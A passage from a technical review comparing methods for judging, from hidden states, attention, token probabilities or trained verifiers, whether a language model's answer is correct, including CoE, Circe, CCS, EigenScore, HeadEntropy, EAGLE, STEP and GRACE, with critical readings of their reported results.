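Path length alone scores 74.9 for Qwen1.5-7B in mathematics, so the angle term must be what ruins CoE-R there. CoE-C scores 77.2 on the same answers. Wang and colleagues explain its robustness with a proof that one abnormally long step raises CoE-C by no more than it raises CoE-R. The proof is correct, but it concerns lengths, and the lengths were fine. A simpler reason is that CoE-C makes little use of the angles. For Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, it is within 2.4 points of path length alone in all twelve combinations of model and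 domain. (Llama-2-7B is an exception, with differences of 5 points in knowledge and 9 in understanding.)

Wang and colleagues also report that combining length and angle beats using either alone in 14 of 16 cases, taking the better of CoE-R and CoE-C each time. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, CoE-R beats both of its parts in seven of eight cases, while CoE-C does so in only one. CoE-R gets more out of the angles, but it is also the version that can fail badly, so it is hard for a user to choose between them.

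### Tests by other researchers

CoE did worse in *Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran it as a baseline on four newer models, two of which write long reasoning before they answer. Across six benchmarks, its AUROC ranged from 38 to 75 and averaged 61. It beat the simplest alternative, the probability the model gives to its own output tokens, in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. On GSM8K and MATH, which the original tests also used, it averaged 64.

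A larger problem appears in *Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025). They measured the length and the angle separately on three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters. Because the reasoning ran to thousands of tokens, they cut it into segments of 500 tokens, computed the path across layers for each segment, and averaged the results. The tasks were graduate-level science questions, problems from the 2025 AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students), and finding the shortest route through a set of points.

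Path length had a mean AUROC of 58 across models and tasks, with a standard deviation of 17. On the same 30 AIME problems, it scored 79.5 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 29.5 for Qwen3-14B, so longer paths went with right answers in the first model and wrong answers in the second. The set is small, with five attempts per problem, but a 50-point gap is hard to explain as noise. The angle was more reliable. When Vilas and colleagues counted less turning as a sign of correctness, the mean AUROC was 67, and eight of the nine combinations of model and task scored above 50.

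So the half of CoE that failed on Qwen1.5-7B did better here, and the half that CoE-C mostly relies on did worse. Without labels, a user cannot tell in advance which half will work on a new model.

The score is also poor at detecting which steps of a solution are wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports 52.4 for CoE-R and 53.6 for CoE-C on GSM8K solutions. The task is hard for most methods, and the best other baseline reached 62.6. CoE-C did better on made-up arithmetic expressions, at 69.4.

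Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026) also compute a score from how hidden states change across layers. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, they report that this score separates right from wrong answers better than existing methods on several question-answering datasets.

### Circe: looking inside each step

Each step of a CoE path is the sum of the attention block's and the feed-forward block's outputs, so two steps can be identical even when the blocks contributed quite differently. *Circe* (Miao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) adds a measurement that separates the two blocks' contributions, and combines it with the path score and the token probabilities.

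Let $a_{t,\ell}$ be what attention adds to token $t$ at layer $\ell$, and let $G_\ell$ be the feed-forward block of that layer. Circe runs the block twice, once with attention's addition and once without it, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta m_{t,\ell} = G_\ell(h_{t,\ell-1} + a_{t,\ell}) - G_\ell(h_{t,\ell-1}).$$

This is the change in the feed-forward output that attention caused at that layer. Circe averages both $a$ and $\Delta m$ over the tokens of the answer. It then asks whether the attention addition at one layer points in the same direction as the feed-forward change at a layer slightly further on:

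$$c_r = \operatorname*{mean}_{r<k\le L}\ \cos\big(\overline{\Delta m}_k,\ \bar a_{k-r}\big), \qquad \text{CIC} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_R}{R}.$$

CIC stands for component interaction consistency, and $c_r$ is the average agreement between layers that are $r$ apart. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Miao and colleagues set $R$, the largest gap between compared layers, to 4. This choice makes little difference for Qwen2-7B in mathematics, where the full method has an AUROC of 77.4 when it compares only neighbouring layers and 77.7 with gaps of up to four.

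A high CIC means that successive layers push the hidden state in similar directions. It does not measure an early layer's effect on a later one, because the feed-forward change at the later layer comes from that layer's own attention, not from the earlier attention it is compared with.

The second ingredient is representation geometry (RG), which is CoE-R with a tiny constant in the denominators to avoid division by zero. The third is likelihood confidence (LC), based on the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

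$$\text{LC} = \frac{1}{1+\text{NLL}}, \qquad \text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid \text{question and earlier tokens}).$$

If the tokens typically have a probability of 0.9, the NLL is about 0.1 and LC is about 0.9. A typical probability of 0.6 gives an LC of about 0.66.

CIC and RG can be negative, so Circe first squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1 with $b(z) = \tfrac12\big(1 + z/(1+|z|)\big)$. This keeps their order: the toy path scores of 0.04 and 1.01 become 0.52 and 0.75. The final score is a weighted sum,

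$$\text{Circe} = (1-\lambda)\big[\alpha\, b(\text{CIC}) + (1-\alpha)\, b(\text{RG})\big] + \lambda\,\text{LC}.$$

Miao and colleagues picked $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ for each domain using labelled development questions, so Circe is less free of labels than CoE.

Path shape gets 0.88 of the total weight in reasoning and 0.65 in mathematics, but only 0.03 in knowledge, where CIC gets 0.76. Recalling a fact seems to have little effect on the overall shape of the path, or at least little that CoE-R detects.

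### What Circe adds

Miao and colleagues tested five chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same six datasets. Circe's average AUROC is 77.4 in mathematics, 69.9 in reasoning, 65.9 in knowledge and about 69.9 in understanding. In each domain it beats the best of twelve other label-free scores by 3.1 to 7.4 points, and it ranks first in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and domain.

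An ablation that removed one component at a time shows where the improvement comes from. The figures are averages over the five models and six datasets.

| Ingredients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token likelihood (LC) only | 59.5 |
| Attention and feed-forward agreement (CIC) only | 65.9 |
| Path shape (RG) only | 66.2 |
| CIC and RG | 68.9 |
| CIC and LC | 69.2 |
| RG and LC | 69.7 |
| All three | 71.8 |

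Adding token likelihood to the path score improves it by 3.5 points, and adding CIC as well gives another 2.1. A user who already computes CoE-R can therefore get most of the improvement by adding token likelihood alone, without running any feed-forward block twice.

Token likelihood is the weakest ingredient alone, but removing it does the most harm. Miao and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose two scores follow bell curves with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the gaps between the averages for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, with $\delta_1$ the larger. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the weaker one helps whenever $\rho < \delta_2/\delta_1$, and the best mixture has a gap of

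$$D = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \frac{(\delta_2 - \rho\,\delta_1)^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

If two scores with AUROCs of 68.9 and 59.5 were uncorrelated, combining them would give an AUROC of about 70.8. The measured value is 71.8. The comparison is rough because the inputs are averages over many models and datasets, but it suggests that token likelihood and the hidden-state scores make largely different mistakes. If so, adding a weak score to a strong one is worthwhile beyond Circe too, as long as their errors are unrelated.

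In this comparison, CoE falls behind another label-free method on knowledge questions. CoE-R averages 59.0 and CoE-C 58.5, against 60.8 for length-normalised entropy, which samples several answers and measures how uncertain the model was about their tokens. The comparison is shaky, though, because Miao and colleagues probably reused Wang and colleagues' entropy figures and reran only CoE. They used a random four-fifths of the questions, yet their entropy figures match the earlier ones to the second decimal place for the three models that both papers tested. Between the two papers, CoE-R's knowledge score fell from 63.1 to 58.0 for Qwen2-7B and from 64.2 to 60.2 for Llama-3-8B. With Wang and colleagues' CoE-R figures for the three shared models, its average would be 61.1, slightly ahead of entropy.

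The two models that only the newer paper tested give a cleaner comparison. CoE-R scores lower on both, with 49.3 against 60.6 on Qwen2-1.5B and 64.6 against 69.7 on Qwen2.5-14B. So CoE is probably weak on knowledge questions, even if the overall average is poor evidence for it.

To imitate questions arriving from mixed sources, Miao and colleagues also tested Circe on a pool of GSM8K, which is easy, and TheoremQA, which is hard. With Llama-3-8B, CoE-C scores 79.9 on the mixture, compared with 73.1 on GSM8K alone and, in the earlier tests, 60.5 on TheoremQA alone. Circe rises from 76.1 on GSM8K to 83.2 on the mixture. These gains need a different explanation from robustness, which is the one Miao and colleagues give. If most right answers come from one source and most wrong answers from the other, telling the sources apart is nearly enough to tell right answers from wrong ones. Asking the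 model whether its answer is right scores 79.3 on this mixture, compared with 44.2 on the ordinary mathematics sets. With Mistral-7B, CoE-R does not show the effect and scores only 62.8 on the mixture.

Such a score could still help the company abstain, but neither paper tests whether it can choose among several attempts at one question.

### The analogy with slow and fast thinking

Wang and colleagues arrived at CoE through an analogy with human psychology. Daniel Kahneman and others distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (system 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (system 2). In their account, people who answer correctly tend to deliberate, and so follow a longer route than people who answer wrongly, who tend to jump to a conclusion. If the hidden states are a model's "latent thinking path", that path should be more roundabout when the answer is right.

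Under this analogy, wrong answers should take a more direct route. Qwen2-7B's right answers did have longer paths, but its wrong answers turned more, which Wang and colleagues describe as a sign of unstable thinking. The analogy doesn't explain why a longer path should indicate careful thought while more turning indicates confusion. A similar explanation would have fitted just as well if the differences had gone the other way.

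A "longer" path also doesn't mean that the model took more steps or spent more time, as a person does when deliberating. A language model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the question is easy or hard. The toy path through (3,3) has two steps, just like the path through (1,1), and scores higher because its middle vector is bigger.

Models can deliberate for longer by writing more tokens before answering, and there the evidence points against the analogy. Vilas and colleagues also followed the hidden states along the reasoning text, from one 500-token segment to the next. Answers were less likely to be right when the states moved more in total (a correlation of −0.38). When the answer was right, the states ended further from where they started but took a more direct route. Jiang and colleagues found much the same from token to token, after using labelled examples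 to pick out the directions in which right and wrong reasoning differ most. In right reasoning, the states moved away from their starting point almost in proportion to the text's length, while in wrong reasoning they drifted more like a random walk. These results don't refute the measurements behind CoE, which track movement across layers rather than along the text, but they make it hard to maintain that roundabout paths in hidden states are a general mark of careful thought.

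The analogy also implies that hard questions should produce longer detours, because they call for more deliberation. But CoE-C did better on a mixture of GSM8K and TheoremQA than on either set alone, which would be unlikely unless Llama-3-8B's answers to the easier GSM8K questions had higher CoE-C scores overall. This suggests that the easier questions produced longer detours, though the evidence comes from only one model. The reversals between models are also a problem, because if path length measured deliberation, Qwen3-14B would be more likely to solve AIME problems when it deliberated less.

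Averaging over tokens may account for some of the pattern. Wang and colleagues observed that the middle layers' vectors lay closer to the origin for wrong answers, which shortens the path and widens the angles. But each of those vectors is an average over tokens, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter one. The average of (3,0) and (3,0) has length 3, while the average of (3,0) and (0,3) has length about 2.1. An answer with more varied text could therefore have a shorter average vector even if its individual hidden states were just as long. If wrong answers ramble more, or mix words and symbols differently, CoE could detect that without measuring anything about how the model reached its conclusion. Comparing right and wrong answers of similar length and wording, ideally to the same question, would help separate the two explanations.

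## Other scores computed without correctness labels

Unlike internal consistency and CoE, the earlier method contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe, but without correctness labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to answer yes-or-no questions from hidden states alone.

### Training a probe on consistency

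The user writes each question twice, once with each answer ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No"). The model reads both versions, and the user keeps the hidden state of each version's last token. One version is true and the other false, but they also differ in their last word. To remove that difference, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector.

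A linear probe then turns each vector into a probability that the statement is true. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two versions, training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make it zero, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, which is 0.85 in the first example. The score for a model's answer is the probability of whichever answer the model gave.

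The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ for every question leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues computed the test accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, which requires only enough labels to make one binary choice. They also describe a way to make that choice without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one of them must be false, so the claim that both are true is also false, and the group the probe assigns that claim to is the false one.

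Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Choosing the answer the model gave the higher probability, after balancing the two answers, scored 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on labels scored 83.7 per cent. Most of CCS's advantage over the models' own probabilities comes from T5, where it was 12.7 points, while on the other four models it averaged under 2 points.

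CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. This may not show that CCS can recover a model's knowledge when its output is wrong, because Burns and colleagues saw similar behaviour when the answers in the prompt were correct. The extra text may have lowered the model's accuracy whether or not the answers in it were true.

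CCS takes little compute. It makes two passes through the model per question, generates no text, and fits one linear probe on a batch of questions.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss cannot distinguish truth from other properties. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, $p^+$ can be 1 and $p^-$ can be 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities then always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value.

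The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear probe might not be able to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They took prompts about film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. CCS accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes detected the added word perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, each prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. (As Farquhar and colleagues note, the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer.)

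The consistency requirement may not matter much. Burns and colleagues also tried taking the direction in which the differences between paired vectors vary most, and this scored 70.1 per cent, almost as much as CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods make similar predictions. Both seem to pick up whatever stands out most. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the "Yes" or "No" ending, and CCS implicitly relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

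Burns's reply to this kind of objection was that a model would have only a few truth-like features, so one could list them and identify which represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Identifying the right one would probably also require some outside information about what is true, which CCS was meant to avoid needing.

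CCS doesn't require collecting correctness labels, but it still has to be trained, so it can fit a quirk of the batch the user happened to train it on. A fixed formula such as CoE avoids that risk because it isn't fitted to any data, though it may still measure the wrong thing.

### EigenScore: the spread of several answers

Another approach is to sample several answers to the same question and treat disagreement as a sign of error. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, measure the disagreement in hidden states rather than in words. Their method, EigenScore, samples ten answers and keeps one vector from each, the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. With these $K$ vectors as the columns of a matrix $Z$, the score is

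$$\Sigma = Z^\top J Z, \qquad \text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i.$$

The matrix $J$ subtracts from each vector the mean of its own components, so each entry of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how similar two answers' vectors are. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$, where $\alpha = 0.001$ keeps them all above zero. More of them are large when the vectors point in many different directions. A high EigenScore means varied answers, which are more likely to be wrong.

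When all the answers are identical, only one eigenvalue exceeds 0.001. When asked who has won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the Detroit Red Wings" every time, though the right answer is the Montreal Canadiens. This gave one eigenvalue of 5.23 and nine of 0.001, for a score of −2.63 (the published scores use base-10 logarithms). When asked what the princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, the same model correctly answered "electors" every time. The score was again −2.63, because no measure of disagreement can distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated right one.

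Chen, Liu and colleagues try to reduce such errors by clipping extreme values in the model's second-to-last layer, which makes its answers less uniform. Clipping raised AUROC by 0.6 to 1.2 points in the four cases they report.

The score also depends on phrasing. In the printed examples, the number of eigenvalues above 0.001 matches the number of different wordings among the ten answers. Asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying Mass in Latin, the model answered 1969 nine times and 1965 once, in six different wordings. The score of −1.59 was above the threshold of −1.74, so the method flagged the answer as wrong. It was wrong according to the dataset's gold answer ("from 1967 onwards"), but the ten answers differed mostly in wording.

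On LLaMA-7B, EigenScore did better than a score based on word overlap between the ten answers EigenScore used, which needs no hidden states. EigenScore's AUROC was 80.4 against 74.8 on CoQA and 81.5 against 74.9 on SQuAD, two sets of questions about a supplied passage. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, its AUROC was 82.7, slightly below the 83.6 of a score based on the token probabilities of a single answer.

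Nearly all the computing time goes into generating the extra answers, since the matrix calculation takes only 0.06 seconds per question. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 methods, including CCS and EigenScore, on 17 datasets and found more generally that gathering the evidence often takes more computation than any other step. They also found that access to a model's internals raises the best achievable results, but that methods with this access do not reliably perform better.

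The company could use EigenScore to decide which questions to hold back, but not to choose among the ten answers, because they all share one score. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes LLM-Check, a related method from 2024 that avoids the extra sampling by applying a similar formula to the tokens of a single response.

### HeadEntropy: how widely attention spreads

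HeadEntropy also needs just one answer, but it uses attention weights instead of hidden states. Each attention block contains several heads, and for every token each head assigns weights to the tokens so far, which sum to one. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, measure how spread out these weights are:

$$s = 1 - \sum_j a_j^2,$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. Putting all the weight on one token gives 0, and spreading it equally over four gives 0.75. HeadEntropy averages $s$ over tokens and then over every head in every layer, and counts a lower average as a sign of a correct answer. Since it uses all the heads, it needs no labels to select them. Labels enter only in an optional version, which trains a classifier to weight the heads.

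The spread $s$ also measures how easily small changes in a head's inputs would alter its attention weights. Ostmeier and colleagues base the direction of the score on a theory that training settles the attention patterns behind well-learned facts, so patterns that still change easily suggest unfamiliar material. They checked this on five training checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. The spread fell on questions whose answers the model had just learned, but the effect was only about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1.

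Across five models and five datasets, HeadEntropy had a mean AUROC of 0.736. The next best training-free score, an attention statistic from LLM-Check, had 0.685, and the average of the final layer's hidden states had 0.597. The hidden-state average is a crude baseline because it ignores how the states change across layers. Ostmeier and colleagues did not test CoE, so their results don't show that attention is a better source than hidden states.

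HeadEntropy's scores also varied widely between models. It scored 0.80 to 0.82 on three Qwen3 models and 0.733 on Gemma-4-12B, but only 0.536 on Llama-3.1-8B, where the entropy of the token probabilities scored 0.723. Without the Qwen3 models, HeadEntropy averages 0.63 and token entropy 0.71.

Llama was the only one of the five models that did not write out its reasoning before answering, and the length of that reasoning could be part of the explanation. Attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text. Equal weights give a value of 0.90 over ten tokens and 0.999 over a thousand. If models reason for longer on questions they get wrong, HeadEntropy would partly measure length, and none of the nine baselines tests for this.

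In the abstract, Ostmeier and colleagues write that the untrained score matches a hidden-state probe on new domains. In their appendix, that probe scores only 0.62, while a probe trained on HeadEntropy's features scores 0.74. They seem to have confused the two probes in the abstract, and correcting this makes the comparison more favourable to HeadEntropy.

Calculating the score reportedly adds less than 1 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. This assumes that the attention weights are available, but much fast inference software computes attention without storing them.

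### EAGLE: a self-rating read from several layers

EAGLE, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, starts by asking the model to rate its own answer. Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, show the model the question and its answer and ask for a number from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct). They don't use the digit it would write. Instead they apply the logit lens to each of the last few layers, average the raw scores for each digit across those layers, and convert the averages into probabilities $w_0$ to $w_9$. The confidence is the expected rating:

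$$C = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s\,w_s.$$

If the digit 9 has a probability of 0.6 and the digit 5 has 0.4, the expected rating is 7.4, although the most likely digit is 9. Dividing 7.4 by 9 gives a confidence of 0.82.

EAGLE's main advantage is calibration. Xiao and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by confidence and average the gap between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. For Llama-3-8B, the average gap over three datasets was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for the best of four other methods. The corresponding AUROCs were much closer, at 61.6 and 60.5. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the same model had a gap of 0.4 points and an AUROC of 55.1, so its confidence was about right on average but did little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

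Labels probably helped with the calibration. Xiao and colleagues tuned EAGLE's settings, mainly the number of layers to average, on separate training and validation questions. Including earlier layers may flatten the probabilities and pull the rating towards the middle, which would reduce overconfidence whatever those layers contain. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the gap fell from 18.8 points with the last layer alone to 1.7 with several layers. A user with the same labels could have fitted a simple correction to the last layer's rating, but the paper doesn't compare EAGLE with that approach.

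Xiao and colleagues also used EAGLE to choose among five answers to the same question. Compared with always taking the first answer, this raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 71.3 to 74.8 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 67.5 to 69.4 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. They did not compare it with a plain vote among the five answers. EAGLE needs one extra pass over the question and answer, and it works on answers of any length.

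### STEP: following the options through the reasoning

STEP, from October 2026, needs no hidden states or attention weights. It applies to questions with a fixed set of options and asks how early, and how firmly, the model's reasoning favoured its final choice. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, have the model write its reasoning with one step per line. They then cut the text after each line, add "Final Answer:", and read the probability of each option. If $q_i$ is the probability of the model's eventual answer after step $i$ of $T$, the main version of the score is

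$$\text{STEP} = \frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{\beta i/T}.$$

A positive $\beta$ gives later steps more weight. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 over three steps, the plain average is 0.63, and setting $\beta$ to 3 raises the score to 0.78.

A simpler version measures the share of steps at which the final answer is already the most likely option. This is similar to internal consistency, but uses reasoning steps instead of layers. Yu and colleagues compared both versions with CoE on the same generated answers. The table shows AUROC multiplied by 100.

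| Model and dataset | CoE-R | CoE-C | Share of steps | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 64.4 | 64.9 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 55.5 | 56.1 | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Belebele | 55.3 | 55.8 | 78.7 | 84.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 57.3 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 59.2 | 53.6 | 77.5 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, CommonsenseQA | 54.2 | 51.2 | 77.3 | 81.7 |
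| Llama-3-8B, Belebele | 59.7 | 52.9 | 87.3 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 56.5 | 56.1 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

STEP beats the better CoE score by 11 to 33 points, and even the simple share of steps beats that CoE score in every row. So on multiple-choice questions, there is little reason to use the path of the hidden states if the option probabilities are available.

It is less clear that the earlier steps are needed. Weighting later steps more heavily improves on a plain average by less than one point, but on Llama-3-8B the AUROC stays level even when $\beta$ is 10 or more. With five steps and a $\beta$ of 10, the last step has 86 per cent of the weight. The probability of the chosen option after all the reasoning might therefore work nearly as well on its own, and computing it would take a single pass. Yu and colleagues don't report that test, and their probability baselines average over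 the whole generated text, most of which is reasoning.

STEP takes one pass per reasoning step, usually fewer than ten, and generates no new text. It requires an interface that returns the probabilities of the options, and each option must begin with a different token. Like internal consistency, it could score only a small share of the company's 1,000 answers, because most of the questions have no fixed options.

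## Training a verifier from answer keys and worked solutions

Xie and colleagues contrasted internal consistency with two trained methods. Both learn from examples how far to trust the reasoning a model writes out, and neither uses hidden states. Ye and Durrett fit a few numbers that adjust the model's confidence in a finished answer. Khalifa and colleagues train a separate network that helps choose each step of a solution as the model writes it.

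### Checking an explanation against the text

In 2022, Ye and Durrett found that asking InstructGPT to explain its answers did not reliably improve them. On three sets of 250 questions, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 5, depending on the task and on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Many of the explanations were also false. But if false explanations tend to accompany wrong answers, checking an explanation can help show whether the answer is right.

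The first test used made-up puzzles. In one, Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, and Christopher agrees with Kevin. Danielle and Kevin are students, and Thomas is a plumber. The question is who hangs out with a student, and the answer is Mary. The model answers first and then explains, always in the same form: "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle." To explain the answer "James" in this form, it would have to claim that Thomas is a student, which is not in the puzzle.

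Ye and Durrett's rule goes through InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and returns the first one whose explanation uses only facts from the puzzle. This raised accuracy from 52.4 to 74.8 per cent with no training. The rule can still miss errors. It would accept "Christopher, because Kevin is a student and Christopher agrees with Kevin", since both facts are in the puzzle, although agreeing with a student is not the same as hanging out with one. The rule also relies on explanations that follow a template and on a text that states every relevant fact word for word, so it would help little with the company's customer questions.

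Adversarial HotpotQA is closer to real use. Each question needs facts from two paragraphs, and two more paragraphs contain misleading near-copies of those facts. Ye and Durrett read the model's explanations for all 250 test questions and judged whether each was true to the paragraphs. When the model explained before answering, this judgement matched whether the answer was correct 80.0 per cent of the time. Only 62.0 per cent of the answers were correct, so trusting only those with true explanations would have worked much better than trusting all of them.

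### Replacing the human reader with word overlap

The hand judgements served only for analysis. For the automatic method, Ye and Durrett replaced them with word overlap. For each sentence $E$ of the explanation, they find the paragraph $P$ that contains the largest share of its words, and the explanation as a whole gets the score of its worst sentence:

$$v = \min_{E}\,\max_{P}\,\frac{|E \cap P|}{|E|}.$$

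One of their examples asks how many chapters the most famous manga by Yōko Shōji has. The correct answer is 24, but InstructGPT took 64 from a misleading paragraph about another title and wrote that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters. Three of those five words appear in the correct paragraph, so the sentence scores 0.6. With 24, four would appear and it would score 0.8. The other sentence of the explanation scores about 0.75, so the whole explanation scores 0.6 with 64 and would score about 0.75 with 24.

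In another example, the model was asked who was older, George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but then wrongly answered Atzerodt. This explanation also scores 0.75 when counted the same way, because word overlap cannot detect a wrong conclusion drawn from true facts. Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal.

The calibrator combines this signal with the model's own confidence:

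$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(W[p; v] + b),$$

where $[p; v]$ is the list of the model's answer probabilities with the overlap score added at the end. Training sets the weights $W$ and the offsets $b$ so that the adjusted probabilities $\hat p$ fit the gold answers of a few extra examples. On HotpotQA, $p$ is a single number, the probability of the model's answer, so there are only two weights to learn. If they came out equal, an answer with a probability of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.6 would rank below one with 0.8 and 0.75.

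### What the calibrator gained

On HotpotQA, Ye and Durrett measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage. It was 59.6 with an ordinary six-example prompt, 64.4 when the prompt included explanations, and 68.8 with a calibrator trained on 64 labels. The calibrator therefore contributed just under half of the total gain. Its contribution must come from word overlap, because rescaling a single probability does not change the order of the answers.

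With explanations in the prompt, the model was right 58.2 per cent of the time on average. Ranking its answers randomly would give an area of about 58, and ranking them perfectly would give about 90. The calibrator raised the area from about a fifth of the way between these two values to about a third. The results varied considerably across five sets of training examples, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

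E-SNLI is a different kind of task, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. There are three answer probabilities, so $W$ and $b$ contain 15 numbers, and the adjustment can change which answer has the highest probability. The results are therefore percentages of correct answers after adjustment, and do not measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

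| Method on E-SNLI | 32 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 56.8 | – |
| Ordinary prompt, calibrator on probabilities only | 61.9 | 63.9 |
| Prompt with explanations | 59.4 | – |
| Prompt with explanations, calibrator on probabilities only | 64.4 | 65.4 |
| Prompt with explanations, calibrator on probabilities and overlap | 64.2 | 68.5 |

The main reported gain is in accuracy, which rises from 56.8 to 68.5 per cent with 128 labels and 32 written explanations. Of those 11.7 points, 2.6 come from putting explanations in the prompt, 6.0 from refitting the probabilities, and 3.1 from word overlap. The word-overlap gain is only about eight of the 250 test questions, and with 32 labels word overlap adds nothing.

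Overlap also probably doesn't measure whether an explanation is true here. In one example, the premise is about a person in black who is bowling, and the hypothesis is that the person is a girl. The correct explanation for "neither" is that not every person is a girl, and only two of its six words appear in the premise. The calibrator has a separate weight on overlap for each of the three answers, so it may just have learned that explanations for "neither" tend to use words that aren't in the premise.

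Ye and Durrett also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, directly on the same 128 examples, and it reached only 54.9 per cent. So with this little data, fitting a few numbers on top of a large model worked better than training a small model for the task.

### Surface features on newer models

InstructGPT is long out of date, but two tests from 2026 give a rough idea of how well features of this kind work on newer models. *CoRA* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a logistic regression, about as simple as Ye and Durrett's calibrator, to predict correctness from surface features of a model's written reasoning. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before any further training, the AUROC was 0.67 to 0.82 on mathematics problems but only 0.50 to 0.61 on medical and science questions. The test is not quite the same, since these questions generally come without a passage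 to compare the explanation with, but the company's questions may not have one either.

Word overlap may also affect people's trust more than it should. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a trivia tournament that paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI systems, and tested 57 features of the systems' explanations individually. A language model rated whether each explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning was coherent. These ratings predicted whether the answer was right with 76 and 72 per cent accuracy respectively. Word overlap was one of the better predictors of which explanations the players chose to follow, at 63 per cent, but it was not among the six best predictors of correctness. These results support Ye and Durrett's suggestion that a language model could eventually take over judging explanations.

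### GRACE: finding the wrong step by comparison

GRACE, a method by Khalifa and colleagues, trains a verifier, which they call a discriminator, to tell right steps from wrong ones rather than to check whether an explanation matches a source text. It creates training examples of right and wrong steps by comparing a model's failed solutions with reference solutions.

For each training question, the model generates many solutions, and GRACE keeps those with a wrong final answer, since each must contain at least one wrong step. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 100,000 of these per task (80,000 according to their appendix). MultiArith, a set of elementary arithmetic problems, has only 289 training questions, so they collected around 300 wrong solutions per question. They also tried creating wrong steps by editing reference solutions, but this did not help because the errors didn't resemble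 the model's own mistakes.

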